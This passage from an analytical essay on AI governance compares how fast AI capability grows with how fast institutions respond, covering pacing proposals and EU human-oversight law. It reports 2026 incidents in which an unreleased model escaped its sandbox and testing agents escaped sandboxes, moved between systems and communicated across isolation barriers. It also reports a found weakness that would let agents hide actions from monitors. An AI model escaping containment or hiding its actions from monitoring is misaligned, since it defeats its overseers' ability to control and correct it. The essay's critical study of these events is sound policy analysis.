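The record gives less support to Narayanan and Kapoor on whether people will use the time that slow adoption gives them. Dependence on satellite signals grew over decades, yet governments neglected the backups. Slow adoption doesn't give people an incentive to respond. Automated tools may also take over the work of control. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, such tools were already reviewing more code changes than people were by April 2026. If AI takes over most of the checking as well as most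 of the work, people will lose one of the roles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep.

Makrehchi (2025) supports the more hopeful view in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, arguing that institutions eventually absorbed earlier shocks, including the printing press, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. But institutions can govern a technology without being able to reverse it. Treaties and deterrence, for example, have limited the use of nuclear weapons but have not undone their invention. The historical record is also biased towards shocks that civilisation survived, because nobody would be left to write about one that destroyed it.

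Makrehchi accepts that AI could be different, and proposes several tests. One compares how fast the technology changes with how fast institutions respond. AI counts as a continuation of earlier revolutions if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, and as a break with them if change overwhelms these institutions within months.

### How far technology moves during a response

If a capability doubles at regular intervals, its growth while an institution prepares a response is:

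growth = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

The table uses doubling times of seven and four months, which match METR's original estimate for AI time horizons and the more recent ones.

| Response time | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
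| 24 months | 10.8-fold | 64-fold |

Suppose agents can complete two-hour tasks when a regulator starts writing rules for them, and the rules take a year to finish. By then, agents will be able to complete tasks of six and a half hours if they improve at the slower rate, or 16 hours if they improve at the faster rate.

An agent that completes tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A law that makes companies pay for the damage their agents cause applies no matter how long the agents can work, but a list of banned techniques may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

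An institution that is always a year late stays behind by the same factor if the J-curve is exponential. If the curve is hyperbolic, that factor keeps rising, and no institution with a fixed response time could keep up for long. On the hyperbolic curve 20/(20 − t), with t in years, technology grows by 10% between years 9 and 10, doubles between years 18 and 19, and triples between years 18.5 and 19.5.

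In the 2017 column *How technology might get out of control*, Buchanan reports research suggesting that accelerating change could soon make the normal way of making rules ineffective. People usually study the possible harm, involve everyone affected and agree on limits. They aim for something like what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. But agreement takes time, and a new technology may change what the parties want before they reach it.

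In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper about the consequences of faster computing, Sandberg gives a general condition for losing control. An organisation is unlikely to deal with a challenge that changes faster than the organisation can notice, understand and react to it. Sandberg compares this to an empire whose army takes so long to reach a rebellious province that the rebels can raise their own army. Empires dealt with this by letting local governors act without asking the capital. An AI company could similarly let its security staff stop a training run without senior managers' approval.

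Reacting late can also be worse than not reacting at all. Sandberg points out that someone who steers a boat too slowly tends to overcorrect, making it swing from side to side. Similarly, a regulator who relied on year-old evidence might ban something that had become harmless and overlook a new danger.

People can respond faster if they prepare. Sandberg says that when events move too fast for careful thought, people may still have time to carry out a plan they made earlier. If a legislature has already spent a year writing emergency powers and specifying what triggers them, officials could use them within a day. Trading pauses on stock exchanges also follow rules set in advance, and they are faster still because they are automatic.

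A prepared response works only if it has the right trigger. A trigger that is too sensitive produces false alarms, and one that measures the wrong thing misses real danger. Sandberg warns that market circuit breakers stop the events their designers described but may let through anything else, which creates a false sense of security. Similarly, an alarm that detects contact with the internet would catch an agent leaving its sandbox, but not agents exchanging forbidden messages inside it.

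Governments could also slow the technology down. Sandberg doubts that anyone can control the growth of technology in general, because it is too broad, useful and unpredictable, but he thinks speed limits on particular activities are feasible. If a limit lengthened a doubling time from four months to eight, the technology would grow 2.8-fold instead of 8-fold during a 12-month response.

Slowing technological change can sometimes increase risk. Sandberg uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between a state risk, which lasts as long as a situation does, and a transition risk, which comes from the change itself. Delay allows more preparation for a transition but prolongs a state risk. Suppose that advanced AI could remove other dangers that carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, but that introducing it carries a 5% chance. A two-year delay that lowered the 5% to 4% would be worthwhile, because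 it would remove one percentage point of risk and add only about 0.2. If the other dangers carried a 1% chance each year, the same delay would add about two points and do more harm than good.

### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI paused part of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause lasted two weeks. It covered models that OpenAI was preparing to release and applied to their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

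Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused a second time after the escape of 20 September, which a configuration error had made possible. This time it stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access.

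The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. It intends to keep access off until it believes its other safeguards are adequate.

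These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work, repair its defences and restart under stricter conditions. They had little effect on the overall pace of AI progress. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 6% in 11 days. A pause of that length gives a company time to fix software, but is much too short for a legislature or a court to respond.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when its repairs were good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not object beforehand. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two reviewers that it had patched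 all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The dispute over pace

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

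1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The essay links to an open letter, also called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei did not ask companies to stop training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making AI reliably follow human intentions.

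The second step is necessary because a company that slows down alone loses out to its rivals. Suppose that two rivals would each gain 3 points if both slowed down. If only one does, it loses 4 points and its rival gains 6. If neither does, both stay at zero. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from slowing down together. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law, for instance, restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.

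Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the proposal and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also supported it, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack or the September escape, which both happened during OpenAI's own testing and training.

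Amodei's proposal would also benefit Anthropic commercially. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let leading developers take more time without losing their commercial advantage, so smaller rivals might find it harder to catch up. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned companies against using safety concerns to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Amodei's conflict of interest is a reason to examine the details of any limit, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

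Governments were less receptive than the companies. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Both reactions reflect the same problem as the example of the two companies, but between countries.

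On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

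Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor checks it independently. A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

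The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". It gives the board committee clear authority to demand repairs, but the committee is part of the company, and no outside body gains the power to stop a training run.

After a meeting at the White House on 3 December, the signatories committed to forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. The companies will write these standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company had met its standards without showing that they were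 strict enough.

US authorities still have some power over AI companies. Baker Botts reports that the FTC has opened an investigation that could compel executives to testify. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI and is due to report around the start of February 2027. These laws mostly apply after harm is done, but the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent it.

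*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) goes further than his first essay and outlines possible legislation. This would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and govern the general pace of frontier development. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says the company has taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

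He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Any legal speed limit would need a measurable threshold. Anthropic's index of how much research is led by AI is one candidate, but a regulator could hardly rely on it while Claude supplies the ratings.

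### Laws that require human oversight

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, though there are exceptions. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

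The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out in more detail what human oversight should involve. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess people for welfare benefits or help to run critical infrastructure. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate to the system, an overseer must be able to:

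- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unusually
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities. A second check helps most when the two people make unrelated mistakes. If each then wrongly confirms half of the false matches, only a quarter will get past both. But if both defer to the same computer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will add little.

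Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the stop button and Article 26 deal with two of the obstacles to reversal by providing a technical means and giving somebody the authority to use it. Neither reduces the disruption that stopping causes, so an overseer at a hospital or a power company may still be unable to press the button without causing unacceptable harm.

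Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies often fail. He examined 41 of them and found that they relied on people for tasks that research suggests people cannot do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had concluded in a 2010 review that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Requiring people to remain aware of the bias is therefore unlikely to be enough.

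Green also argued that ineffective oversight can do harm. It may reassure the public about an algorithm that an agency should not use at all, and it shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the algorithm to the employee who was supposed to catch them. He proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, then let the public review the plan before going ahead.

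Article 14 is stronger than many of the policies Green criticised, because it requires oversight to be effective and places duties on developers as well as users. But it doesn't say how to measure effectiveness or how many decisions one person may oversee. A developer could test oversight by hiding known errors among real cases. If an overseer with ten seconds per case caught 6 of 20 errors but 16 with two minutes, the organisation would know it needed more staff or fewer decisions.

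These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but a law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The EU had not finished the technical standards that companies need to comply, so the original deadline might have caused confusion instead of improving oversight. But the delay also makes the EU's response slower. In the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027, a capability that doubles every seven months grows almost fivefold, and one that doubles every four months grows 16-fold.

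Article 14 would probably not have applied to most of the agent incidents of 2026 even if it had been in force. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and much of the unauthorised activity happened at that stage.
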